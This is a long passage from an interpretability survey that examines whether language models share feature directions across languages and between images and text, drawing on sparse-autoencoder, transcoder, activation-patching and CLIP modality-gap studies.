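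In all the 12-layer models, the average score was low in the first layers, rose in the middle and fell again towards the output. Llama 3.2 1B showed a similar pattern. The model trained without English had the same curve, with a peak in layers 5 and 6, so the shared middle layers can't be an English vocabulary into which the other languages are converted. The experiment can't establish the paper's claim that sharing is a fundamental property of the architecture, because training a model without English doesn't rule out other causes, such as the benefit of learning a fact once and using it in several languages. The four-layer models had similar scores in every layer, so depth also affects the pattern.

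The fall near the output may also look larger than it is, because the average gives more weight to entries active more often. Suppose a layer has nine entries that all five languages share, each active on 1% of tokens, and one purely French entry active on 20% of tokens. The plain average is 0.9, but the weighted average is only 0.31, so late layers could keep most of their shared concepts and still have a low score.

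The researchers also traced how the models arrived at particular predictions. For a sentence like "Winter, spring, summer, and autumn are the four", the middle layers used groups of entries that were active in all five languages. For "It was a piece" and the French *J'ai bu une tasse* ("I drank a cup"), where the next word is a preposition, most groups were specific to one language. Prepositions depend heavily on each language's grammar, so the languages have less in common here.

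A rare language also doesn't always benefit from a shared feature. When prompted in Arabic for the opposite of "men", the model trained on 90% English didn't activate a group of entries for men and women that was active for most of the other languages. Adding the group's direction to the model's activations restored the correct answer. In models trained on 50% English or less, the Arabic prompt did activate the group. Tokenization also puts Arabic at a disadvantage. The tokenizer splits an average Arabic word into 1.97 tokens, compared with 1.53 for English, and the model's first few layers put the fragments back together. The researchers assembled these groups by hand and tried many intervention strengths, so the examples illustrate a mechanism but don't measure how common it is.

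### Whether dense language features get room of their own

The language entries near the output are few but very active. In the evenly mixed model, some are active on 50% to 100% of the tokens in their language. Most of the tokens on which they are inactive come at the beginning of a text, where it may not yet be clear whether the language is French, English or German. The entries get information about the language through linear connections from earlier entries and the token embeddings.

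To test whether these entries control the output, the researchers set the ones for the original language to zero and added those for a target language, with strengths taken from a translated prompt. The target-language word rose substantially in the ranking of possible next tokens, but making it the top prediction usually required also changing other entries or searching for the right strength.

Such entries are compatible with the prediction that dense features get room of their own, but their density is not evidence for it. A feature for "this text is French" has to be active on most French tokens, however much room it has. Researchers also choose these entries partly for their density. In this study, an entry counts as a language entry only if it is active on at least 3% of all tokens, and Andrylie and colleagues set a similar condition.

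Researchers could test the prediction by comparing how much language directions overlap with concept directions in models trained on different language mixtures. An entry active on 80% of French tokens has a density of 0.16 in the evenly mixed model's training text, but 0.02 in the text of the model trained on 90% English. If density determines how much room a feature gets, the French direction should overlap with concepts more in the second model. The models and transcoders have been released, so others could check this.

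The arrangement seems more complicated than one direction per language, because each language has several dense entries. In Llama 3.2 1B, Andrylie and colleagues found that these entries were often active on the same tokens, and that some had strongly correlated strengths. The French entries, for example, might represent several properties of French text, or the dictionary might have divided one property among them. Dominant languages also have fewer dense entries, which again suggests that a model treats its most common language as the default.

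The transcoder paper reports that languages share between 77% and 89% of their language-specific entries with one another, and presents this as a sign of convergence towards English. Overlaps this large can't be correct under the paper's own definition, which counts an entry as French only if at least half of the sequences that activate it are French. An entry could meet that condition for two languages only if exactly half its sequences were in each.

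The researchers also trained the models further on Arabic, Chinese or German, and the dictionary entries changed most in the late layers. In the early layers, this training improved how the models assembled word fragments in Arabic and German but not in Chinese. The paper suggests that Chinese takes up more of the model's capacity and leaves less for other languages, but this remains a guess because the paper doesn't measure capacity in activation dimensions, neurons or parameters.

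### Changing one part of "the opposite of small"

A better test of composition would change one part of a representation and check that the model produces the right word, not just a word in the right language. Anthropic's researchers did this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, using the English, French and Chinese prompts for the opposite of "small". They report that the shared features activate a concept of largeness, which the model then turns into a word in the language of the question.

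The circuit has three parts: an operation (finding an opposite), the word it applies to ("small") and a language. Features for details such as an opening quotation mark in French keep track of the language. Together with the shared "large" features, they activate output features for a particular word, such as "big" in Chinese. The researchers changed each part separately:

- They suppressed the features for opposites and added features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt. The model then gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt.
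- They replaced the features for "small" with features for "hot", again from an English prompt. The model gave the opposite of "hot" in the appropriate language.
- They replaced the early features that identify the language. The model gave the same answer in the new language.

The first two results are hard to explain if the model stores only joint features, because a feature for "synonym in English" should not help it find a French synonym. The third result comes from a test that the XLM-R experiments lacked, in which the language changes but the meaning of the answer stays the same. The features closest to the output are still joint, because the model must eventually select "big", *grand* or a Chinese character.

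One reason for caution is that replacing opposites with synonyms required six times the normal activation, and the output did not change until about four times. This suggests that the chosen features carry only part of the information about the operation, or that other parts of the circuit counteract the change. Of the 27 features in the shared parts of the circuit, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in every prompt's simplified diagram. The method also could not trace one important step, which works by changing the attention pattern.

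English seems to be the default, as in the models trained on five languages. The shared "large" features have stronger direct connections to the English output than to the outputs in other languages. Those outputs rely more on features for saying a particular word in a particular language.

The researchers also compared the features active on whole paragraphs with those active on their translations. The two sets overlapped most in the middle layers, and the overlap was larger in Haiku than in a smaller model.

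### How much different models share

The amount of sharing varies enormously in one comparison of five models. Bogdanov and Huang (2026), in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*, gave the models school mathematics problems in English, German, French, Spanish, Russian and Chinese. They kept only problems that a model solved correctly in all six languages, and trained sparse autoencoders on the activations from its written reasoning. Each autoencoder allows 128 active entries per token. The shared fraction is the proportion of these 128 that are active in both of two languages. The table also shows the amount of training data, calculated by dividing the number of activation vectors by the number of layers:

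| Model | Problems solved in all six languages | Training vectors per layer | Shared fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 137 | 122,000 | 87–96% |
| Qwen3-4B | 202 | 387,000 | Rises with depth from 11–15% to 50–62% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 151 | 252,000 | Much the same as Qwen3-4B |
| Phi-3-mini | 63 | 59,000 | 1–17% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 60 | 46,000 | 4–6% |

Bogdanov and Huang conclude that architecture seems to matter more than size. Another explanation is that the dictionaries differ in quality. The dictionaries for the two models with the least sharing were also trained on the least data. Llama's dictionary had fewer than four training vectors for each of its 12,288 entries. A poorly trained dictionary might well use different entries for the same concept.

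The comparison also doesn't align the same words in different languages. Each model wrote its own solution in each language, and Bogdanov and Huang matched tokens by counting backwards from the end of the reasoning. "Dog" and *chien* would count as shared only if they happened to be about the same distance from the end, or if the features stayed active for long stretches of text. Llama's 4% to 6% is still more than the 1% or so that two random sets of entries would share, but a few entries that are active on almost every token could account for the excess. Such entries could also inflate Gemma's figure, since 110 constantly active entries would be enough for a shared fraction of 86%, whatever the problem.

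Bogdanov and Huang also tested what the shared entries do by replacing the strengths of these entries in one language with those from another and measuring how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. The probabilities usually changed less when the replacement strengths came from the same problem than when they came from a different one. This suggests that the entries carry some of a problem's content across languages.

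A second set of dictionaries had an added training objective that rewards similar activations for the same problem in different languages. This made the languages look more alike in almost every layer. Exchanging shared entries also became less disruptive per entry in all 25 layers tested in the Qwen models, but more disruptive in all 16 tested in Gemma. Similar activations therefore don't guarantee that a model can use a feature from one language in place of its counterpart from another.

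Some features for grammatical concepts are also shared across languages. Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), cited by Bogdanov and Huang, found such features with SAEs and tested their effects with interventions. This is compatible with the language-specific groups for prepositions in the transcoder study. A model could, for example, have one feature for "plural" and still need separate features to choose a French or German ending.

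A feature's depth in the model seems to depend on how many languages share it. In Llama 3.2 1B, Andrylie and colleagues found most of their language-specific entries in the middle and late layers. Entries shared by two to eight of the 15 languages had a similar distribution, but those shared by nine or more were mostly in the early and middle layers. All of these entries had to be active on more than 10% of the tokens in some language, so we can learn little from them about rare concepts such as "dog".

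### How a dictionary can hide composition

Dictionaries provide only indirect evidence about composition, because their training can favour joint entries. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, warn that some ways of combining features might systematically hide important ones from dictionary methods, a possibility they call dark matter. The usual sparsity penalty gives a simple example. Suppose a model represents "dog in French" as the sum of two orthogonal directions of length 1, one for "dog" and one for "French". A dictionary with an entry for each needs a total strength of 2. A dictionary with a single entry halfway between them reconstructs the same activation with a strength of √2, about 1.41. The penalty on total strength is therefore 29% lower for the joint entry, even though the model uses composition. Limits on the number of active entries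 have the same bias, since one joint entry replaces two separate ones. The advantage is much smaller when many concepts are active together. With 100 concepts and one language, dividing the language among 100 joint entries reduces the total strength by only about 1%. A joint entry is therefore weak evidence that the model has a joint feature. Separate entries for a concept and a language are more informative, because the penalty disfavours them.

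A dictionary can also list the same concept more than once. Wattenberg and Viégas describe a model that stores a pair of items by transforming the second with a matrix *A* before adding it to the first. "Dog" then has the direction **v** in the first position and *A***v** in the second, and a dictionary would probably have separate entries for the two, which they call echo features. A model could mark languages in the same way, by rotating every concept instead of adding a language direction. "Dog" and "chien" would then look like unrelated joint features unless someone identified the rotation. The small differences that Chang and colleagues found between languages in the middle layers of XLM-R are some evidence against large rotations, but they don't rule out a rotation that leaves the overall pattern of variation unchanged.

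### The layers where language and content take effect

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by intervening on activations directly. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) took sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another, such as from Hindi to English and from Kashmiri to Chinese. They copied the activation at the last token of the successful prompt into the unsuccessful one, one layer at a time. They repeated this with activations that carried no information about the sentence in question, including one from an unrelated sentence and the average over all successful prompts. They also tried keeping the original activation and adding the average difference in activation between successful and unsuccessful prompts.

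In Gemma-3-4B, every version of the intervention began to switch the output to English at layers 15 and 16. The chrF++ score measures how closely a translation matches a reference, on a scale from 0 to 100. Copying the layer 16 activation from a successful prompt for translation into English raised the score against the English reference by 28.5 points. Copying an activation from an unrelated sentence raised it by the same amount, and adding the average difference raised it by 29.4. The switch to English therefore behaves like a single direction that can be added to the activations for any sentence.

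Information about the sentence itself took effect one layer later. When both prompts asked for the same target language, the activation from the matching sentence did better than one from an unrelated sentence by 0.43 points at layer 16 and 4.43 points at layer 17. The effect was clearer on a reading test with four answer options. Copying activations from a language in which the model answered correctly gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17, while copying them from unrelated questions gave about 25%, the same as guessing.

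The same order appeared in two other models:

| Model | Number of layers | Switch to English | Content of the sentence | Choice between closely related languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

In Llama, the switch to English was gradual and overlapped somewhat with the arrival of content. Qian and Scherrer also caution that they changed only the last token of the prompt. The tokens of the source sentence could have carried the content in earlier layers, so the layer where it takes effect at the last token may not be the layer that computed it.

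Their results show that a dictionary can miss much of a language direction. In Gemma, they used the 50 most relevant dictionary entries to try to rebuild the direction that switches the output to English. These entries captured 80% of it at layer 13 but only 48% at layer 15 and 54% at layer 16, where the direction takes effect. The output was in English at most 5% of the time after interventions on selected language entries, compared with 76% to 97% after interventions with copied or averaged activations. The dictionary reconstructed the activations well overall, so poor reconstruction is unlikely to explain these results.

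By contrast, Andrylie and colleagues could steer Llama 3.2 1B towards a language with their dictionary entries. Their result may differ from Qian and Scherrer's because they changed many entries in several layers at every token, and gave the model no prompt. Qian and Scherrer changed a single layer at a single token, after a prompt that named the target language.

Closely related languages gave the opposite result. The 50 most relevant entries captured 91% to 95% of the difference between Swedish and Nynorsk, a written form of Norwegian, and between Ukrainian and Russian. Yet changing them had almost no effect on which of the two languages the model produced. Copying the whole activation did little better, switching 6% to 7% of outputs at the layers where the difference was clearest. Activations at other tokens may determine the output language, or the process may be spread over several layers.

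## Whether images and text share directions

Researchers who compared image and text directions for the same concept found that they overlap but often don't coincide. Earlier experiments had suggested that a photograph of a dog and the word "dog" share one direction. Such sharing is less obvious between images and text than between languages, because a language model processes French and Chinese through the same layers, while images usually enter a multimodal model through a separate network.

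### A Spider-Man neuron and a semantic hub

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has an image encoder and a text encoder that each turn an input into a single embedding. Training pulls the embeddings of an image and its caption together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh et al., 2021) examined neurons near the output of the image encoder. One of them responds to photographs of someone in a Spider-Man costume, drawings of the character and the written word "spider". Because these inputs all have the same theme, the neuron represents a shared feature.

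In these experiments, however, photographs, drawings and written words all passed through the image encoder as images, so we can't tell from this neuron whether the text encoder uses the same direction. The sharing does affect how CLIP classifies images. When Goh and colleagues put a paper label reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod.

Wu and colleagues (2024) proposed the semantic hub hypothesis and tested it in language models, including some that accept images. The hypothesis is that the middle layers represent different kinds of input in one space of meaning, organised around the kind of data that dominated training, usually English text. When the researchers decoded activations from these layers into words, they often got English words related to the input, even if the input was an image or text in another language. Changing the activations in ways derived from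 English text also changed the outputs for other kinds of input as predicted, so the models seem to use the shared space in their computations.

Interventions like these can work even if the image and text directions for a concept aren't identical. If the two directions have a cosine of 0.6, adding the text direction with a strength of 1 raises the readout of the image direction by 0.6. A strength of about 1.7 raises it by 1, as much as adding the image direction itself would. Similarly, some features in Claude 3 Sonnet respond to images although their dictionary was trained only on text, but this doesn't show that the image and text directions are identical. An image can activate such a feature if the activations it produces partly overlap with the feature's direction.

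### Two reasons to share

CLIP's training compares images with text by taking the dot product of their embeddings, so the image and text directions for "dog" have to overlap but don't have to be equal. A language model such as Qwen2.5-VL instead receives an image as a series of vectors for small patches, which it processes alongside the text tokens. When training scores only the text the model predicts, it doesn't directly compare patches with words. But the model has already learned about dogs from text, and it can apply that knowledge to an image if a patch activates the same direction as the word "dog".

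This difference matters for the toy models' prediction that image-only features, such as a fur texture, will share dimensions with text-only ones, such as a closing bracket. CLIP's loss multiplies each image embedding by many text embeddings. If fur and brackets lay along the same dimension, every furry image would become more or less similar to every text with a bracket. Features that never occur in the same input can therefore still interfere in CLIP's output. The prediction makes more sense for language models that process both kinds of input in the same layers.

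### The modality gap

*Mind the Gap* (Liang et al., 2022) described the modality gap in CLIP and similar models. These models' embeddings all have length 1, so they lie on a sphere, with images in one narrow cone and captions in another. *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings* (Dhimoïla, Fel et al., 2026) measured the gap in six such models as the distance between the average image embedding and the average caption embedding. On COCO, a set of captioned photographs, the gap was 0.82 for CLIP and 0.72 to 1.05 for the other five.

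A distance of 0.82 is large. In an equal mix of images and captions, the difference between the averages contributes a variance of (0.82/2)², or about 0.17, along one direction. Every embedding has length 1, so the total variance can't exceed 1. That one direction, out of CLIP's 512 dimensions, therefore accounts for at least about 17% of the variance.

To see why training leaves the gap in place, we can write an image embedding as its content **x** plus an offset **a** that all images share, and a caption embedding as its content **y** plus an offset **b**. Their similarity is:

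(**x** + **a**) · (**y** + **b**) = **x** · **y** + **x** · **b** + **a** · **y** + **a** · **b**

If both offsets are orthogonal to all content, the two middle terms are zero. The last term is the same for every pair, so it doesn't affect which caption best matches an image. Dhimoïla and colleagues prove a more general version, in which the parts specific to each modality can vary from one input to the next. Removing these parts preserves the ranking as long as they are orthogonal to each other and to the shared content.

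We would expect a dense modality direction to look roughly like a constant offset, since "this is an image" is true of every image. But within the image encoder this feature is always on, so it carries no information, and a bias can represent it. Liang and colleagues also found that encoders with random weights already produce narrow cones, and that different starting weights produce different cones. The gap can therefore exist before the model has learned any features. A modality direction would be more informative in a language model, where later layers could use it.

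The offset looks much like a single feature in the dictionaries that Dhimoïla and colleagues trained on image and text embeddings. The strongest one-modality entries were nearly identical, with an average cosine of 0.96 among the text-only ones. No two of these text-only entries were ever active on the same input, and together they were active on 46% of inputs, or most of the captions if captions made up half of the data. In effect, many entries represented the same text offset, so counting text-only entries would exaggerate how much content is specific to text.

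The gap is more than an offset, however. Dhimoïla and colleagues compared two ways of removing it. They either subtracted each modality's average or removed every dictionary entry that was active almost exclusively in one modality. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the points of one cloud have to move to match the other. Recall is the proportion of inputs whose correct partner ranks first in a batch of 256 pairs. All rows in this table use embeddings that a dictionary has reconstructed:

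| Change to the embeddings | CLIP: distance between averages | CLIP: Wasserstein distance | CLIP: recall | OpenCLIP-L: Wasserstein distance | OpenCLIP-L: recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.68 | 88.2% | 0.75 | 96.4% |
| Subtracting the averages | 0.01 | 0.69 | 89.8% | 0.67 | 96.6% |
| Removing one-modality entries | 0.04 | 0.36 | 76.0% | 0.56 | 96.4% |

Subtracting the averages slightly improved recall, so the offset doesn't seem to be needed to match images with captions. But it left CLIP's image and text clouds as far apart as before on the Wasserstein measure. Removing the one-modality entries brought them closer together. According to the paper's abstract, this doesn't harm performance. That holds for OpenCLIP-L, a large open-source counterpart, but CLIP's recall fell by 12 percentage points, so some of the removed entries must have helped CLIP match images with captions.

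The offset also depends on the data. Dhimoïla and colleagues subtracted averages computed on LAION, a large collection of captioned web images, from CLIP's embeddings of COCO images and captions. The COCO image and caption averages were still 0.35 apart, compared with 0.81 before. An average contains a dataset's typical content as well as a modality marker, and that content varies between datasets. For example, LAION captions often read like product listings.

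Dhimoïla and colleagues report that entries active in both modalities lie at right angles to the modality directions. This fits the toy models' prediction that a modality direction should overlap little with shared concepts. But, as with XLM-R, directions in high-dimensional spaces are often nearly at right angles. CLIP's loss could also explain the result, because if the text offset overlapped with "dog", photographs of dogs would match every caption a little better, including captions for other images.

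### Dictionaries that find more shared features

Most dictionary entries in a standard sparse autoencoder trained on both images and captions respond to only one modality. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (Costa, Fel and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a modality score, which is an entry's average strength on images divided by the sum of its average strengths on images and on captions. An entry that responds only to images scores 1, and one that responds only to captions scores 0. On CLIP embeddings of COCO, most entries in standard dictionaries scored close to 0 or 1.

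Costa and colleagues then trained a dictionary that uses matching pursuit. A standard encoder calculates the strengths of all entries at once, whereas matching pursuit works in steps:

1. It finds the entry that best matches the embedding.
2. It subtracts that entry's contribution.
3. It repeats the search on what is left, for a set number of steps.

With this method, many more entries had scores in the middle range. The researchers found similar results for three other models. They suggest that the early steps remove what is specific to each modality, leaving images and captions more alike. This explanation is consistent with the dictionaries of Dhimoïla and colleagues, which also use matching pursuit and have strong, nearly identical offset entries.

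Dhimoïla and colleagues assume that a truly shared concept has the same average energy, or squared strength, in images and in captions. They therefore added a bonus to the dictionary's training objective for activating the same entries with similar strengths on an image and its caption. They trained the dictionary on a million LAION pairs, with eight entries per dimension and 20 active at a time. The bonus has to be small because, at more than about ten times their usual setting, the dictionary developed entries that were always on, which makes any two inputs look similar.

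To find which entries bring images and captions together, they scored every pair of entries. The score multiplies how strongly the two are active together on matching images and captions by the cosine of their directions. They then divided the total score for pairs with at least one entry active in both modalities by the total for all other pairs. With the bonus, this alignment ratio rose from 0.33 to 4.23 for CLIP and from 0.71 to 1.48 for SigLIP2, a similar model from Google. According to the paper's figures, the ratio rose more than tenfold only for CLIP, although the text describes an increase of that size across models. For the other five models, it rose by a factor of between 1.6 and 3.9.

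A ratio of 4.23 means that pairs including a shared entry account for 81% of the total, and 1.48 means 60%. Both are less than the abstract claims, since it attributes the entire alignment signal to shared entries. The definition of "shared" is also generous, because an entry qualifies if at least 5% of its energy comes from each modality, so it can have 19 times as much energy in images as in captions. According to Dhimoïla and colleagues, the exact threshold makes little difference because most entries either get similar amounts of energy from both modalities or get nearly all of it from one.

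Since the bonus rewards agreement, we would expect it to produce more shared entries even if the model had no shared features. Dhimoïla and colleagues checked for this with artificial embeddings whose true features they knew. When matching image and text features had different directions, dictionaries with and without the bonus recovered the features about equally well. When the directions were nearly identical, the ordinary dictionary learned spurious one-modality entries. The average match between its activations and the true ones was 0.29, compared with 0.52 for the dictionary trained with the bonus. This suggests that a small bonus doesn't create false shared features, at least in data this simple.

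Another test of the shared entries used text to edit image embeddings. Each edit started from a photograph of a garment and a written description of how the target garment differed. Retrieval was scored from 0 to 1 by averaging recall among the top 10 and top 50 results. For SigLIP2, the starting image alone scored 0.683. Adding the description's embedding raised the score to 0.787, and adding only the part from shared entries instead raised it to 0.798. With the full description, a simple distance-based classifier could tell the edited embeddings from those of real target images 99% of the time. With only the shared part, its accuracy fell to 61%, where guessing would give 50%. Directions from text can therefore be used to edit image embeddings, and most of their useful content comes from shared entries.

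### The same embeddings, counted six ways

The two matching pursuit studies seem to disagree. Costa and colleagues found more shared entries with matching pursuit than with standard dictionaries. But when Dhimoïla and colleagues compared alignment ratios on CLIP, plain matching pursuit had the lowest of all:

| Dictionary | 8 entries per dimension, 20 active | 64 entries per dimension, 50 active |
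|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.46 | 1.71 |
| JumpReLU | 0.96 | 1.41 |
| TopK | 1.98 | 1.77 |
| BatchTopK | 0.97 | 2.71 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.33 | 1.13 |
| Matching pursuit with the bonus | 4.23 | 2.69 |

The first four dictionaries differ only in the rule that determines which entries are active. TopK, for example, keeps a fixed number of the strongest entries for each input.

The two studies probably disagree partly because they measured different things. Costa and colleagues counted the entries in the middle range, however weak, whereas the alignment ratio gives more weight to strong entries. A dictionary could have many weak shared entries while a few strong one-modality entries account for most of the alignment. The studies also used different data, and Costa and colleagues probably used different settings.

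In the smaller dictionaries, shared entries account for 25% to 81% of the alignment, even though the embeddings are the same. In the larger ones, BatchTopK without a bonus does as well as matching pursuit with one. We can't use any one of these dictionaries to determine how many features images and text share in CLIP.

### Comparing the directions themselves

In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary on images and another on captions. A single dictionary trained on both has only one direction per entry, so it can't show how far the image and text directions for a concept differ. The researchers matched entries between the two dictionaries by how strongly their activations correlated across COCO image-caption pairs, then measured the angle between the matched directions.

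In all four models tested, entries with higher correlations had more similar directions, but even pairs with a correlation of at least 0.8 did not have identical ones. In CLIP, the image and text directions for baseball had a cosine of 0.58, or an angle of about 55 degrees. For policemen, the cosine was 0.50, or 60 degrees. Both pairs overlap much more than two random directions would. Larger versions of the four models gave similar results.

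Some of the difference could come from the dictionaries, since two dictionaries trained on the same images with different starting weights would also disagree somewhat. In the comparison by Dhimoïla and colleagues, small TopK dictionaries for CLIP differed by an average of 0.31 between training runs. The distances for baseball and policemen (1 minus the cosine) are 0.42 and 0.50. The two measures may not be on exactly the same scale, and strongly correlated entries are probably more stable than average, but retraining alone might explain a good part of the difference. The dictionaries also allowed only eight active entries per input, so an image entry for baseball may have to cover grass and crowds, which captions often leave out.

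Lee and colleagues also prove that if images and captions have a modality gap, at least one concept must have different directions in the two modalities. The proof assumes that an image and its caption activate exactly the same features with the same strengths. Even under this assumption, the result doesn't show that ordinary concepts such as "baseball" have different directions, because a single constant offset would be enough to cause the gap.

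### What happens when one entry has to serve both

Suppose a dictionary has to represent an image direction and a text direction for one concept, and the cosine between them is *c*. Two entries can represent both directions perfectly. The best single entry points halfway between them and leaves a fraction (1 − *c*)/2 of each direction's squared length unexplained, which is 21% for baseball. If reconstruction is the only objective and the dictionary has enough entries, we should therefore expect it to use separate entries for images and text, even if the concept is shared.

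A bonus for agreement can reverse this. In the simplified case Lee and colleagues analyse, a bonus like Dhimoïla and colleagues' makes one entry better than two if its strength exceeds 2(1 − *c*)/(1 + *c*), which is 0.53 for baseball. Dhimoïla and colleagues used a strength of about 0.0001. The two losses are scaled differently, but the gap is so wide that their bonus probably affected the choice between almost equally good dictionaries and did not force distinct directions together.

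Lee and colleagues tested the effect on CLIP with 2.8 million image-caption pairs and 32 active entries per input. All methods had the same total number of dictionary parameters, so each separate dictionary had half as many entries as the shared one. They measured error and retrieval on COCO, and classification on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled images, using only the active entries:

| Dictionary | Reconstruction error | Correct caption ranked first | Images classified correctly |
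|---|---|---|---|
| One for both modalities | 0.090 | 6.1% | 15.7% |
| One, with the bonus of Dhimoïla and colleagues | 0.091 | 4.7% | 13.0% |
| One, with a stronger grouping penalty | 0.105 | 7.1% | 26.6% |
| Two, before matching | 0.089 | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Two, after matching | 0.089 | 16.0% | 25.1% |

Using one dictionary for both modalities hardly affected reconstruction, but adding a grouping penalty, which pushes images and captions to use the same entries, raised the error by 17%. We would expect this from the calculation above, because a shared dictionary without the penalty can keep separate entries for each modality. If most concepts had identical directions in both modalities, though, the shared dictionary should have done better than the separate ones, since each modality could have used twice as many entries. The shared dictionary did do better on artificial data with identical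 directions but not on CLIP, which is modest evidence that CLIP's image and text directions differ.

Matching the separate dictionaries after training only relabels their entries, yet it raised retrieval from 0% to 16%, so images and captions activate corresponding features. In the large OpenCLIP model, matched dictionaries had a much smaller advantage over a shared one (27.4% retrieval versus 26.5%). This model's embeddings have 768 dimensions, while CLIP's have 512. If a lack of dimensions caused images and text to share directions, we might expect the narrower model to share more, but the two models also differ in depth and training data.

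An entry shared by images and text doesn't prove that the model uses one direction for both, just as two entries don't prove that it has two concepts. In an artificial test, Lee and colleagues used 1,024 shared concepts, each with an image and a text direction, and another 1,024 that existed in only one modality. The shared dictionary had 8,192 entries, more than enough to keep these 3,072 directions apart, but it tended to merge a concept's two directions when they were close without being identical.

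### Image patches inside a language model

The dictionary studies so far all examine the output of models trained to match images with text. In *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities*, Liao, Yang and Wei (2026) studied Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, a language model that receives image patches. They trained each dictionary on both patches and text tokens, and many entries responded to both.

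The image side of these entries was less clear than the text side. Liao and colleagues scored entries by how much the inputs that activate them resemble one another. In an ordinary dictionary for layer 15, the score was 0.87 for text and 0.49 for images. An entry for a park bench, for example, might also respond to the grass around the bench.

To improve this, the researchers used the model's attention to group related neighbouring patches into regions. They then added one penalty to make each entry specialise in a particular region and another to make it cover the whole region. At layer 15, the overlap between entries and regions (their shared area divided by their combined area) rose from 0.516 to 0.594. Reconstruction remained almost perfect.

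Although the penalties applied only to image patches, they led to a 4.3% rise at layer 5 in the proportion of dictionary entries whose image and text explanations agreed. One AI model described the images, and another wrote the explanations and judged whether they agreed, so a change this small could partly reflect how these models describe and judge. Still, the language model itself had not changed, so, as with CLIP, the apparent amount of sharing depends on how researchers train the dictionary.

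Each entry in these dictionaries has a single direction for both patches and text, so an entry that responds to both could again be a merger of two similar directions. A more direct test would be to train separate dictionaries on patches and words, as Lee and colleagues did for CLIP, and then check whether later layers respond to the two directions the same way.

### How much a partly shared direction saves

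If baseball has an image direction and a text direction with a cosine of 0.58, we can describe it as two joint features or as one shared feature. In the shared description, the image direction is 0.76 times a shared direction plus 0.65 times an image-only direction, and the text direction is 0.76 times the same shared direction plus 0.65 times a text-only one. Both descriptions fit the same embeddings exactly. Dhimoïla and colleagues built their artificial data around this equivalence, with one set of features shared and the other separate. They point out that it is clear which set is the true one only at the extremes, and a cosine of 0.58 is not close to either.

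The effect on capacity depends on whether the image-only part is the same for every concept. If it is, it works like a modality marker that thousands of concepts can share, so it takes up little capacity. If baseball and policemen each have their own, the model has to store more directions than with full sharing. Subtracting each concept's text direction from its image direction and comparing the results would help to distinguish these cases, as with *Hund* minus "dog". Lee and colleagues' dictionaries can absorb a constant offset into their bias terms, so the differences they measured probably reflect more than a common marker.

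Sharing directions between images and text saves few activation dimensions, even if every concept is shared, because there are only two modalities. With 10,000 concepts, 100 of them active at a time, the compressed-sensing formula from the earlier calculation gives about 530 dimensions for joint features and 464 for shared concepts with a modality marker. If every concept needs separate image and text directions, the model loses at most this saving of about 12%. It may not need any more dimensions than joint features do, because images and captions are never encoded in the same embedding and can use the same dimensions differently.

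Much more of the saving in neurons and parameters could remain. In a language model, a later neuron could read along the direction halfway between the image and text directions for baseball. It would receive 89% of the full signal from either one, and could apply what the model has learned about baseball to both. This wouldn't help CLIP's final embeddings, because no later layers read them.

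## Training runs and model sizes as tests of whether scarce capacity causes sharing

Sharing a feature between languages, or between images and text, can save a model neurons and parameters. This saving may be the reason why models share, or it may be a side effect of learning a fact once and using it everywhere. One way to find out is to make capacity scarcer and see whether sharing increases. If scarcity drives sharing, we should expect the following:

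- Sharing grows during training, as the model fills up with what it has learned.
- When two models train on the same text, the smaller one shares more.
- A model of fixed size shares more when it has to learn more languages.

If sharing increases during training, that would also fit the rival explanation that models share features because reuse is useful, since a model needs time to learn that "dog" and *chien* behave alike. More sharing with more languages is also ambiguous, because each new language gives a shared feature another use. Comparing model sizes is the most informative test, because a large model benefits from reusing a fact even when its capacity is less scarce.

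### Concept neurons in BLOOM

Riemenschneider and Frank followed neurons through training. They used BLOOM-560M and BLOOM-7B1, two multilingual models with 560 million and 7.1 billion parameters, whose developers published checkpoints (copies saved at different stages of training). They also trained their own 257-million-parameter model on equal amounts of text in each of 16 languages.

They chose 200 concepts for BLOOM-560M, such as "earthquake" and "joy", and used 100 of them for the other two models. For each concept, they collected 100 to 1,000 English sentences that contain the word in the right sense and 1,000 that don't, and machine-translated them all. They used average precision, the measure Kojima and colleagues applied to languages, to score how well each MLP neuron picks out the sentences about the concept in each language. They compared the 500 best neurons for each concept across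 languages.

Early in training, the languages' scores had little in common. By the end, pairs of languages in BLOOM-560M shared an average of 83 of their 500 best neurons.

BLOOM-560M has 24 layers. If each has 4,096 neurons, as in the researchers' own model, there are 98,304 in total. (At a width of 1,024, this gives 201 million weights, which fits the paper's figure of more than 200 million MLP parameters.) Two random lists of 500 neurons would then share about 2.5 (500 × 500/98,304). The observed overlap is about 33 times as large.

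Random lists are too easy a baseline, though. The overlap was largest in layers 10 to 17, and if all 500 neurons came from those eight layers, chance would account for 7.6 shared neurons. A bigger problem is that the sentences in each language are translations of the same set. If the sentences about earthquakes happen to contain more numerals than the others, a neuron for numerals will score well in every language. Using different sentences in each language would avoid this.

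Most of the increase came before step 100,000. From then until step 400,000, the pattern of correlations between languages hardly changed. A model that fills up quickly and then has to share would behave this way, but so would one that finishes learning which words correspond. Leino and Tiedemann's Finnish and English models fit steady crowding less well, since the number of language-specific neurons increased again as training continued.

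Related languages shared more than unrelated ones. Hindi and Marathi, which have the same script, were similar, and so were the Dravidian languages Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, which have different scripts. Merging two encodings of "house" should save about as much capacity whichever languages they come from. Scarce capacity alone therefore doesn't explain why related languages share more, although their encodings may be easier to merge.

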